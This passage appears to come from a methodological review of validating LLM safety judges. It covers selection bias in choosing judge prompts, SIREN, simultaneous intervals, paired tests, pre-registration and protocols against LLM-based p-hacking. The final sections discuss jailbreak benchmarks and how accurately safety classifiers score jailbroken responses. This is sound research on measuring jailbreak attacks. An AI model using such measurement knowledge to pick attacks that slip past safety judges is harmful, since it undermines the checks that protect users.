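Xu and colleagues developed SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN) to get a valid confidence interval from repeated splits. They designed it for developers who search through many prompts or programs to improve a language model's benchmark score. It starts after the search has ended:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates. Xu and colleagues used shortlists of six or ten.
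2. Take a pool of test items that the search didn't use, and divide it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Calculate each candidate's average score on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Calculate each candidate's average score on the held-out half, and combine these averages using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.
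6. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap that randomly changes how much each item counts.

The weights come from a softmax function. If candidate k has score s on the scoring half, its weight is

w_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ)

where the sum covers the whole shortlist. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. Suppose five finalists agree with people on 80%, 82%, 84%, 86% and 88% of transcripts in both halves.

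| Temperature | Weight of the 88% judge | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 84.8% |
| 0.01 | 86% | 87.7% |

Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments, which makes the combined figure almost the plain average of the shortlist.

Smooth weights make the confidence interval more reliable. If SIREN took only the top candidate in each split, a small change in the items could replace one winner with another, and the bootstrap wouldn't account for these jumps. With softmax weights, a small change in the items causes only a small change in the weights, so the bootstrap can include each item's effect on both the held-out scores and the weights.

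In simulations by Xu and colleagues with 100 to 2,000 items and two to ten candidates, SIREN's 95% intervals contained their target value in 93.9% to 95.9% of trials. Another simulation varied the gap between two candidates. When the gap was small but large enough to matter, intervals based on picking the top candidate contained their target in as few as 89.8% of trials. Intervals based on softmax weights contained their target in 93.7% to 96.0% of trials across the gaps tested.

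A third simulation tested equally good candidates on 500 items. Reporting the highest score overstated performance by 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. The simulation also compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and one with three. The system with 50 had the higher reported score in 94% of trials, only because it had more chances to get a lucky score. SIREN's intervals for the two systems overlapped in every trial, so it ranked neither system above the other. Requiring separate intervals is a much stricter test than asking which score is higher, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

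### What SIREN's results on real data mean

Xu and colleagues also tried SIREN on the maths and law questions in MMLU-Pro. They used 11 open-weight language models, two search methods and four search budgets, which made 176 combinations across the two subjects. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between each reported figure and a reference value.

| Subject and search method | Highest score | SIREN |
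|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

(DSPy is a software framework that can search for better prompts automatically.)

These results make SIREN look much more accurate than it was, because the reference value is a softmax-weighted average, which is what SIREN estimates. The highest score on a shortlist would exceed that average even without luck, because the best candidate is better than the average one. When the researchers compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 points for SIREN. Each method was also right in 165 of the 176 combinations about whether the search had improved on the default prompt. There was probably little luck to remove, since each evaluation pool had more than 1,100 questions and each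 shortlist had at most ten candidates.

SIREN estimates the performance of a rule that picks one of the finalists at random, with the better ones somewhat more likely to be picked. A developer about to run one judge on 7,700 transcripts needs to know how well that particular judge agrees with people, which SIREN doesn't estimate. SIREN also requires items that the search didn't use, and a developer who has those can run the chosen judge on them instead. SIREN is more useful for comparing ways of searching, for example to see whether a larger budget finds better prompts.

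SIREN's published tests used benchmarks with known answers, so using it to measure agreement with people would extend that work. Percent agreement fits the method easily because it is an average of transcript scores, each 1 if the judge matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. Kappa and Spearman correlation aren't averages of this kind, so they would need a different derivation.

### What if there are no fresh labels?

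When a developer has already used every label to choose a judge and can't get more, a simultaneous confidence interval can at least show how much the selection might matter. The same is true for a reader of a published comparison.

With eleven judges, the chance that at least one ordinary 95% interval misses its true value is higher than 5%, and the winning judge's interval is the most likely to be too high. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all eleven contain their true values at least 95% of the time, so the winning judge's interval contains its true value at least that often, whichever judge wins.

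The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to get intervals that allow for the choice among eleven judges. It divides the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates, so each of the eleven intervals can miss the true value only 0.45% of the time. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.84. For Bloom's Spearman correlation of 0.86 on 40 transcripts, the interval widens from 0.72–0.93 to 0.63–0.95, treating the transcripts as independent. The winner's agreement is still well above zero, but the corrected interval is too wide to distinguish a moderately good judge from an excellent one.

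The Bonferroni correction makes the interval wider than necessary when judges make similar errors. A more exact method is to estimate how correlated the judges' errors are and find the multiplier that covers the largest error among all the candidates. If the correlation were 0.7, the multiplier would be about 2.6 and the interval would be 0.66 to 0.95.

The improvement over Bonferroni can be small. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used this method to test eight or nine related comparisons at once and got multipliers between 2.61 and 2.72. The paper compares these with a Bonferroni value of 2.98, but the correct value for nine comparisons is 2.77.

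The correction has to count every variant the developer tried, including early drafts. If the eleven judges were kept from an original 120, the multiplier should be 3.5 instead of 2.84. Even the larger multiplier isn't enough if the developer wrote new variants after reading earlier variants' mistakes on the same labels, because the labels then influenced which variants existed. The interval also stays centred on the inflated figure, so readers should pay more attention to its lower end than to its middle.

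### Is the winner really better than the runner-up?

When two judges score the same transcripts, only the transcripts on which they differ can show which judge agrees better with the human labels. Comparing the judges' separate confidence intervals is therefore a poor way to choose between them. If judge A matches 265 of 300 human labels and judge B matches 255, their intervals overlap, but the overlap doesn't settle whether A is better.

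Suppose metric A is right on 10 more transcripts than metric B, a gap of 3.3 points. If their yes-or-no answers differed on 30 transcripts, A must have been right on 20 of those and B on 10. If they differed on only 14, A must have been right on 12 and B on two. The second case is much stronger evidence that A is better.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a gap. It swaps the two judges' answers on each transcript with probability one half, then recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The probability is about 0.10 when the judges differ on 30 transcripts and 0.013 when they differ on 14.

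A paired bootstrap estimates the size of the gap between two judges' agreement figures. It redraws the transcripts many times, calculates both judges' agreement on each redrawn set, and records the difference. The 95% interval for the gap would be about −0.2 to 6.9 points when the judges differ on 30 transcripts, and 0.9 to 5.7 points when they differ on 14. Redrawing the transcripts separately for each judge would lose the advantage of having both judges score the same ones.

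For correlations, researchers who compare translation metrics often use the Williams test. Let r_A and r_B be the two judges' correlations with human scores, and r_AB their correlation with each other. With n transcripts,

D = 1 − r_A² − r_B² − r_AB² + 2 r_A r_B r_AB

t = (r_A − r_B) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r_AB) / ( 2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r_A + r_B)²(1 − r_AB)³ ) ]

and t follows a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom if the judges are equally good and the scores are normally distributed. Bloom's top two judges had correlations of 0.86 and 0.75 on 40 transcripts. If their scores had a correlation of 0.80 with each other, t would be 2.1, with a p-value of about 0.04. If it were 0.65, t would be 1.7 and the p-value about 0.10. The test finds smaller differences when the judges are more alike, for the same reason that 14 disagreements gave clearer evidence than 30.

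Deutsch and colleagues compared the three tests on summarisation metrics. They made a deliberately worse version of ROUGE-1 that used only some of the words in each summary, and counted how often each test detected that the full version was better. The permutation test did so most often. The Williams test almost never did, and neither did the paired bootstrap when the correlations were between whole systems.

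The Williams test finds more significant differences when correlations are high. On one set of translation metrics with an average correlation of about 0.9, it found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs. When the researchers lowered the average correlation to 0.6, it found only three. Their results favour the permutation test, but they measured only how often each test found a real difference. They did not measure how often it reported a false one, so a test that reports differences too readily would also do well.

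None of these tests corrects for picking the top two judges from many. To show that the best of eleven judges beats each of the other ten on the same labels, a developer using a Bonferroni correction would need a p-value below 0.005 in each comparison. Alternatively, the developer can identify the top two judges on the selection set and compare them on fresh labels.

If the test finds no clear difference between the two judges, one may still be better, but the labels can't show which. The developer can then choose on cost or stability, as happened with some of the benchmarks described earlier.

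### Does the developer have to choose one judge?

A developer could combine several judges instead of picking a single best judge. Li compared keeping every judge in a panel with keeping only the three, five or ten most accurate. The full panels had between 38 and 174 judges, including reward models, which are trained to score answers. The comparison used four benchmarks made up of pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair specified.

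Both approaches then combined the votes in the same way. Each judge's vote gets a weight based on its accuracy, p, on a set of labelled pairs:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one that is right half the time gets 0. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts against the answer it prefers. The weighted votes are combined into a probability that one answer is better. Li also allows for uncertainty about each judge's accuracy.

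The last step, calibration, adjusts these probabilities to match how often they are right. If the panel is right on only 80% of the pairs for which it reports 95% confidence, calibration lowers 95% to about 80%. Li used half of the pairs to set the weights and the calibration, tested the result on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

The table gives the average log loss, which is −ln of the probability the panel assigned to the right answer. Lower is better, and a panel that always reported 50% would score 0.69.

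| Benchmark | Judges | Top five only | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Keeping all the judges beat keeping the top three or five on every benchmark. It also beat keeping the top ten except on LLMBar, where the two were about equal. More elaborate searches for the best group of judges at best tied with keeping them all, and the searches that tied on the full panels kept most of the judges.

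The argument for this is that a weak judge can still be informative. Its disagreement with the others may mark a difficult item, and calibration can correct for mistakes it makes consistently. Li proves that additional judges can't make the best possible probabilities worse. But the proof assumes that the developer knows exactly how to interpret every combination of votes, which nobody can learn perfectly from a few hundred labels.

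Without calibration, selection worked better. On JudgeBench, the top five judges together were right on 79.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for all 38.

The calibrated results seem unlikely to measure how well the panels identified the better answer. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total log loss, so an average of 0.016 is possible only if the panel was right on at least 97% of pairs. Calibration mainly adjusts confidence, so it shouldn't normally raise accuracy from 74% to 97%. It could do so if nearly all the labels were the same, because the calibrated panel could then give that answer whatever the judges said. If this happened, the comparison is little help in deciding whether to keep weak judges.

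The study also used benchmark labels instead of human ratings of harm, and measured the quality of probabilities instead of agreement. It gives a developer a reason to test a combined panel, but not to assume the panel will agree with people better than the best single judge does.

A combined panel of judges still needs a confirmation set, because the developer fits its weights to human labels. A sensible compromise is to treat the panel as one more variant, compare it with the others on the selection set, and test the winner on the confirmation set. The extra computing is affordable, since at $0.003 per scoring, 38 judges would cost about $880 for 7,700 transcripts, compared with $23 for one.

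### Checking the same labels many times

Developers often revise a judge over months and want to check each version. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, lets them check many versions against the same confirmation labels by strictly limiting what each check reveals.

The developer never sees the confirmation labels or the judge's results on individual transcripts. For each version of the judge, software compares agreement on the selection set with agreement on the confirmation set. If the two are close, it returns the selection figure, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the confirmation figure with a little random noise added. The software also adds noise to the threshold, and it returns only a limited number of confirmation figures before the developer has to collect new labels. The developer learns so little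 about the confirmation labels that it is hard to fit a judge to them, even by accident.

The method needs far more labels than most developers have. With 150 labels in each set and agreement of 85%, the difference between the two figures has a standard error of about four points, even for a judge with no overfitting. The threshold would have to be about eight points to avoid frequent false warnings, so a judge's selection figure could be seven points too high and go undetected. With 10,000 labels in each set, the threshold could be about one point, but those 20,000 labels would cost about $833,000, more than twice the cost of having people label all 8,000 transcripts.

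A developer with a small budget does better to use new labels for each important version. If they plan four versions, they could divide 400 labels into four confirmation sets of 100. They should also decide in advance which version's figure to report, because stopping as soon as a version scores well is another form of selection.

| Method | Human labels needed | What it provides | How it can fail |
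|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation set | 100 for ±7 points, about 540 for ±3 | An unbiased figure for one named variant | The developer uses it more than once, or related transcripts are in both sets |
| Nested cross-validation | No extra labels | A nearly unbiased figure for a way of choosing | Someone has already tuned the prompts on the same labels |
| SIREN | A pool that the search didn't use | A figure and interval for a weighted choice among finalists | Readers take it for the winner's own figure |
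| Simultaneous intervals | No extra labels | Intervals that contain every variant's true agreement at least 95% of the time | The developer leaves out some variants or writes new ones after seeing the labels |
| Williams, bootstrap and permutation tests | No extra labels for two judges chosen in advance | Evidence that one judge is better than another | The two judges are the top two of many |
| Combining all judges | Some to fit the weights and others to test the result | A panel that doesn't depend on picking a winner | The weights fit chance patterns in the labels |
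| Reusable holdout | Thousands | Reliable figures over many checks | With few labels, it misses all but large errors |

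## What does pre-registration add, and what can it not do?

A confirmation set gives an unbiased agreement figure only if the developer keeps it unseen and uses it once, and outsiders usually can't check this. Suppose a paper reports that a judge agreed with people on 88% of 150 held-out transcripts. The published sentence would be the same whether the developer tested one judge once or tested four versions on those transcripts and reported the best.

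The developer may also have changed the statistic. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how widely posts spread on social media. Predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts was close to 100% accurate, but few posts get that many, so a model can be right nearly every time by predicting that none will. With the same data and type of model, predicting the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. Held-out data don't prevent a developer from switching to the more favourable statistic, because both figures could come from posts the model had never seen.

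Pre-registration means recording the plan, with a time stamp, before seeing the data that will decide the result. Readers can then compare what the developer did with the plan. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials this way, and psychologists adopted the practice after many of their findings failed to replicate. In a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

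*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. We would expect this if registration reduces selective reporting. But Hofman and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers who choose to register are more careful to begin with. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much registration itself contributes.

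### A completed registration for one metric

Suppose the developer's 8,000 transcripts come from 800 test scenarios, ten from each, and the developer can afford 600 human labels, at a cost of about $25,000. The metric is the share of transcripts that contain a harmful answer. Before comparing any judge with a human label, the developer registers this plan:

| Item | What the developer commits to |
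|---|---|
| Variants allowed | 120 combinations of five exact model versions, four attached prompts, three thresholds and two aggregation rules |
| Labelling | Draw 600 scenarios at random and one transcript from each. Raters who didn't write the rubric choose "harmful", "harmless" or "unclear" without seeing a judge's verdict |
| Unclear transcripts | Keep them. A second rater chooses "harmful" or "harmless". Report kappa with and without them |
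| Blank verdicts | Run the judge once more, then count a blank as "harmful" |
| Primary statistic | Cohen's kappa with a 95% interval. Also report agreement on harmful and harmless transcripts separately |
| Selection rule | Highest kappa on 300 randomly chosen transcripts |
| Tie-break | Among variants within 0.02 of the highest kappa, take the cheapest. If several cost the same, take the one with the highest kappa |
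| Confirmation set | The other 300 transcripts. A colleague outside the team keeps the labels, runs the chosen variant once and records every access |
| Acceptance threshold | The lower end of the interval for kappa is at least 0.60 |
| If the judge fails | Publish the figure and don't use the judge. Collect 300 new labels before testing a revised version, and stop after two tests |
| Deviations | Log the date, the change, the reason and which labels anyone had seen |

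The plan also has to cover small decisions, such as how to treat a blank verdict, because the developer could otherwise make them after seeing the results. The developer can't count blank verdicts as disagreements, because the rule also has to work on the other 7,400 transcripts, which have no human label. The tie-break needs a second step because variants that differ only in their threshold cost the same to run.

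The acceptance threshold applies to the lower end of the interval so that a mediocre judge is unlikely to pass by luck. If people and the judge each call about 20% of transcripts harmful, the judge needs an observed kappa of about 0.70 to pass. A judge with a true kappa of 0.60 would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a true kappa of 0.75 about 84% of the time. If the threshold applied to the observed kappa instead, the judge with a true kappa of 0.60 would pass about half the time.

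The limit of two tests matters for the same reason. If a developer tests two judges that each have a true kappa of 0.60, using new labels for each, there is about an 8% chance that at least one passes. With no limit, a developer who kept testing such judges would eventually get a pass.

Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two phases, which suits this process well. Before they train or compare any models, researchers complete a form covering the research question, the data, the measure of success and any planned exclusions. After choosing a final model but before testing it, they complete a second form, in which they describe the model exactly, report any changes to the first plan, and state whether they have already had access to the test data.

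For a safety metric, the second record would name the winning variant, give its kappa on the selection set and state how many variants the developer tried. Readers can use the number of variants to judge how much to trust that kappa. A developer who registered 120 variants but tried 400 would have to explain the difference.

Readers can use the log of deviations to decide which changes matter. Suppose a provider withdraws one of the five judge models before the comparison, so the developer drops the 24 variants that used it. Nobody has seen any labels yet, so this change can't favour a particular result. But if the log shows that the developer switched from kappa to percent agreement after the confirmation run, readers should rely on the kappa.

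### How much detail does a plan need?

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust in experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, from the model version to the rule for excluding outliers. Several also apply to LLM judges and are easy to overlook, such as the maximum length of the model's answer, how often to retry a failed request, and how to turn an oddly worded answer into a label. A judge may also refuse to score a transcript because it contains dangerous material, so the plan needs a rule for refusals.

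Vaccaro proposes a registration template that covers these choices. Researchers give the exact model version, since a name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several, and copy the prompts word for word. They also record when they used the model, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. If a language model scores the results, they register its prompt and version, and how they will handle refusals and disagreements between evaluators.

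To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

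On the scale Vaccaro used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could choose specifications that showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect.

The range probably exaggerates how far a typical published result could move. Each specification used only one of the five questions, whereas a study would normally average over several. Combining the questions would leave 486 specifications, probably with less extreme results. The experiment also didn't involve judges or human labels. It illustrates the problem well, but we can't use it to estimate how much a safety metric's agreement with human labels would vary.

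Under Vaccaro's template, researchers also report the history of their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. Trying fifteen prompts isn't necessarily wrong, but the researchers may have registered the one that had already produced the result they wanted. For a safety judge, it is most useful to know whether any of the pilot tests used the confirmation labels.

Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents need registration more than other research because they are both cheap and flexible. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but recruiting participants is expensive. Fixed test sets leave fewer choices in conventional benchmarks, which are cheap to run. Choosing a judge is also cheap and flexible, since the developer could compare 120 variants for about $90. But choosing a judge has one advantage over the experiments Vaccaro describes, because the developer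 can set labels aside for a final test.

### When to register, and who does it

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a step-by-step protocol for evaluating AI systems. Evaluators first set their goals, then design the evaluation and write a project plan, and register it before going further. They may return to an earlier stage if they find a problem, but they document and justify the change. The protocol is mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations.

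Carro and colleagues want evaluators to pre-register partly because commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems well. A developer could report only favourable benchmarks or choose the most flattering metric. In the reports they publish with new models, large AI companies say little about why they chose particular benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. A developer that validates the judge for its own safety evaluation has the same incentive.

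*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists two separate registrations. Before building an evaluation, developers would publish a design stating what it will measure and how they will choose the tasks. After building it but before running it, they would register their hypotheses, methods and decision criteria. The list also includes a check of the LLM judge against independent evidence, a time-stamped record of deviations, and the judge's model, prompt and settings.

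A developer choosing a judge would prevent more by registering before the evaluation exists than by registering just before the confirmation run. The early registration would show, for example, whether the developer narrowed the definition of "harmful" after the first judge flagged 18% of transcripts. The later registration could still protect the agreement figure, but the developer would already have settled on the narrower definition.

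Reuel and colleagues drew the list from a review of 52 papers and wrote it for a panel of experts to consider, so it isn't an agreed standard. They also left pre-run commitments out of their main product, an online tool that gathers published evaluation results into standard cards. Developers rarely publish these commitments, and they feared that asking for them would discourage people from using the cards. A complete card can therefore describe how a developer ran an evaluation without showing what the developer had planned.

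Current reporting falls well short of even these cards. The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in. Some of the missing information may exist in places the tool doesn't search, but readers would struggle to compare most published results with a plan, even if one existed.

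### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Pre-registration works best when the data that will decide the question don't exist yet. A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting participants can't have seen their answers, but a researcher who uses a published language model can run the whole analysis in private, find the settings that give the desired result, and then register them.

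Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a protocol to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Researchers develop an analysis on current models, then register every detail along with a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered analysis on it. They can't have tuned the analysis to that model, because it didn't exist when they registered.

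The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. It might name certain model families and set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. It also needs to cover what happens if a company releases a new family, or if the new model gives too many unusable answers.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the effect a dishonest researcher might want to find didn't exist. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. Chatbots weren't widely available then, so the researchers assumed people had written them all. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change what the diarists ate, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

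They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts deliberately pushed the model towards the false result, for example by describing the diet programme as promising. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model:

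mitigation rate = (hacks that fail on the next model) / (hacks that have a next model to test)

Each hack was tested on the next model, or on the one after it if the next model gave no usable results. On the reviews, 17 of 23 hacks failed, a mitigation rate of 73.9% (95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%). On the diaries, 32 of 44 failed, a rate of 72.7% (95% interval 58.2% to 83.7%).

Most of these results came from models that were already available, so Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 49% to 97%.

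A researcher who knows about the protocol might register the configuration most likely to keep working. Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who chose either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of these hacks still failed. When the researcher limited the eligible models to one company, at least half failed, but some companies had only a few cases.

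The protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of finding real effects. The researchers resampled the diary pairs so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of them. Tests on the next model confirmed these effects about as often as second tests on the original model did. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days over the period they studied.

Many of the diary hacks may have been luck, though. A model choosing between the two days at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that level.

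In their published results for the diaries, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) counted as hacks. When a configuration had counted as a hack with one model, the rate with the next model was 27%, hardly higher. For the reviews, the rate was 12% across all combinations and 26% after an earlier hack, so those hacks carried over more often than chance alone would explain.

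The researcher therefore gained almost nothing on the diaries by searching for a hack, which is the protocol's aim. But 100 new diary pairs might have exposed the lucky hacks just as well, without a new model. Thomas and colleagues didn't test this for false effects.

Waiting for a newer model without registering first wouldn't give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a determined researcher could try many more.

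### Why the next model can't validate a judge

Thomas and colleagues suggest that journals and conferences encourage their protocol for work that uses LLM judges. The protocol could help a developer show that a safety result doesn't depend on a judge tuned to produce it. But the experiment measured whether false results carried over from one model to the next, not how well either model agreed with people.

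Changing the judge model creates a new variant with its own agreement figure, even if the prompt stays the same. Kochelka and colleagues, for example, got very different kappas from the same prompt with different judge models. A developer who replaces the judge model therefore has to measure agreement again.

The old confirmation labels can still give an unbiased estimate for the new judge, as long as nobody used them to choose its model or revise its prompt. The developer runs the new judge on them once and reports the result, whatever it is.

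A developer validating a judge has an easier way to commit before the deciding data exist, which is to register the variant first and pay people to label the confirmation transcripts afterwards. Nobody can have fitted the judge to labels that didn't exist, and the developer can keep the model that did best on the selection set instead of accepting whichever comes out next. Anthropic's team fixed Bloom's prompts before labelling the transcripts, but compared the judge models afterwards.

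### Does registration leave room to improve a metric?

Under all of these proposals, developers can revise the judge as often as they like on the selection set, then register the final version before the confirmation run. They rarely write a good judge prompt on the first attempt, so a plan that prohibited changes would produce worse metrics.

Researchers can also register rules for changing the plan. In Vaccaro's example, they will make a task easier if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, and harder if it rises above 90%. A developer might commit to shortening a judge's prompt if more than 5% of verdicts are blank. But a plan with enough of these rules could permit almost anything, so changes should be limited to the selection stage and the rules for the confirmation run should stay fixed.

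Vaccaro argues that registering an experiment is useful even when anyone can repeat it for a dollar, though some researchers see little point in it. Vaccaro's reason is that published code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal the versions that the original researchers tried and abandoned. For safety judges, repeating the work can also be expensive. Running the judge again costs little, but an outsider who wanted 300 new labels would have to pay about $12,500 and would need access to the transcripts.

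### Can a developer register a confidential plan?

A public plan for a safety evaluation could reveal dangerous prompts or help other developers prepare for the test. Registration services such as AsPredicted let researchers file a time-stamped plan and keep it private until they publish. The developer could also replace the transcripts in the plan with a hash of the transcript file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

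A developer could cheat by privately registering ten different plans and revealing only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework, another registry, eventually makes registrations public. These measures make cheating harder but wouldn't stop someone who used several registries.

Hofman and colleagues suggest that developers could save time-stamped plans alongside their code. This is convenient, but a company that controls the files may be able to change the dates or delete unsuccessful plans. An outside registry or auditor provides stronger evidence.

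### What if someone has already seen the data?

If a developer wants to validate a judge on transcripts that the team has used for months, pre-registration can't change the fact that the team has already seen the labels. One researcher whom Hofman and colleagues interviewed pointed out that people may not know how earlier work with a dataset has influenced them.

New transcripts with new labels solve the problem if the developer can afford them. Otherwise, the developer should record who has seen the existing labels and what they used them for. If one engineer read 20 of the 300 transcripts while fixing a software fault, the developer can report agreement with and without those 20. If the team studied all 300 to write the prompt, they have no confirmation set and should describe the agreement figure as a selection result.

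The judge model may have seen a public dataset's labels in its training data. A developer can't rule this out by promising not to look at the labels. Privately written transcripts that people label after the judge model's release are much safer.

### Can registration become a formality?

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their two forms. In a 90-minute session that included an introduction and a closing interview, each student built a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several wrote vague plans at first and needed reminders to commit to a particular measure or way of handling missing data. One student decided while working that a different method for missing data would be better, but kept to the registered one.

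The researchers then asked what the students would do if the model scored worse than expected on the test data. Three said they would stick to the plan. The other three said they would change the model and test it again on the same data, even though they had just completed forms designed to prevent this. Retesting would make the new score too high unless they reported it as exploratory.

Six students in a short exercise can't show how common this is, and no comparison group worked without the forms. But the answers suggest that filling in a form doesn't teach people why they may use the test data only once. This is a good reason to give the confirmation labels to someone outside the team, who can refuse to run a second test.

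Dishonest developers can still lie about their pilot tests or register a plan after finding the result they want. Vaccaro argues that a dated record makes this riskier, especially if developers also share the judge's raw outputs. The record only helps if someone compares the final report with the plan. A reviewer who sees the word "pre-registered" and checks nothing may trust a result more than they should.

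A developer can also follow a registered plan faithfully and still measure the wrong thing. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers can register a poor measure of real-world success or test it on unrepresentative data. Pre-registration doesn't correct either mistake.

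## Does an unbiased agreement figure make the safety result trustworthy?

Suppose the developer follows the registered plan, the chosen judge passes the test on the 300 confirmation labels, and it then flags 12% of the 7,400 unlabelled transcripts. The judge still makes mistakes, and its agreement figure shows how often it makes them only on transcripts like those in the confirmation set.

The developer drew those 300 transcripts at random, so they represent the other 7,400. The developer will probably use the same judge to score transcripts from next month's chatbot or from a new kind of test, and the 300 may not represent those.

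### Accuracy on different models and attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on which outputs it scores. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, and gave them to four open-weight models, both plainly and with four kinds of jailbreak. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four published safety judges, including a classifier trained by the HarmBench team.

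The main test used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both). Accuracy also varied with the model being tested and the attack. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Responses to plain requests were among the hardest for the classifier to judge for Llama but among the easier ones for Gemma, so the developer couldn't simply distrust the judge on one type of attack.

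Moving the threshold for "harmful" didn't help much. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that one judge would score a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% across the attacks, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These figures don't describe the judges' accuracy on all responses, because people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save money, since most attacks fail and most responses are obvious refusals. People called only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts are clear.)

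Even a good judge can flag mostly harmless responses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 90 of the harmful responses and 297 harmless ones, so only 23% of the responses it flags are harmful. It still agrees with people on 97% of all 10,000. Other judges may do badly on the 387 flagged responses, because judges tend to make the same mistakes and the flagged set leaves out the easy cases.

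The result still matters for anyone who reports attack success rates, because those rates count only flagged responses as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful.

They also suggest keeping only the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Selection bias has probably inflated that figure, because they apparently measured it on the same labels they used to choose the requests.

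### Why did another comparison find reliable judges?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reported a much more favourable result six months later. It tested six automatic evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from one model, none of them refusals, and people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks.

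JADES splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It came first on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier came third. The next table shows results on JailMeter-Eva, with counts calculated from Mu's percentages.

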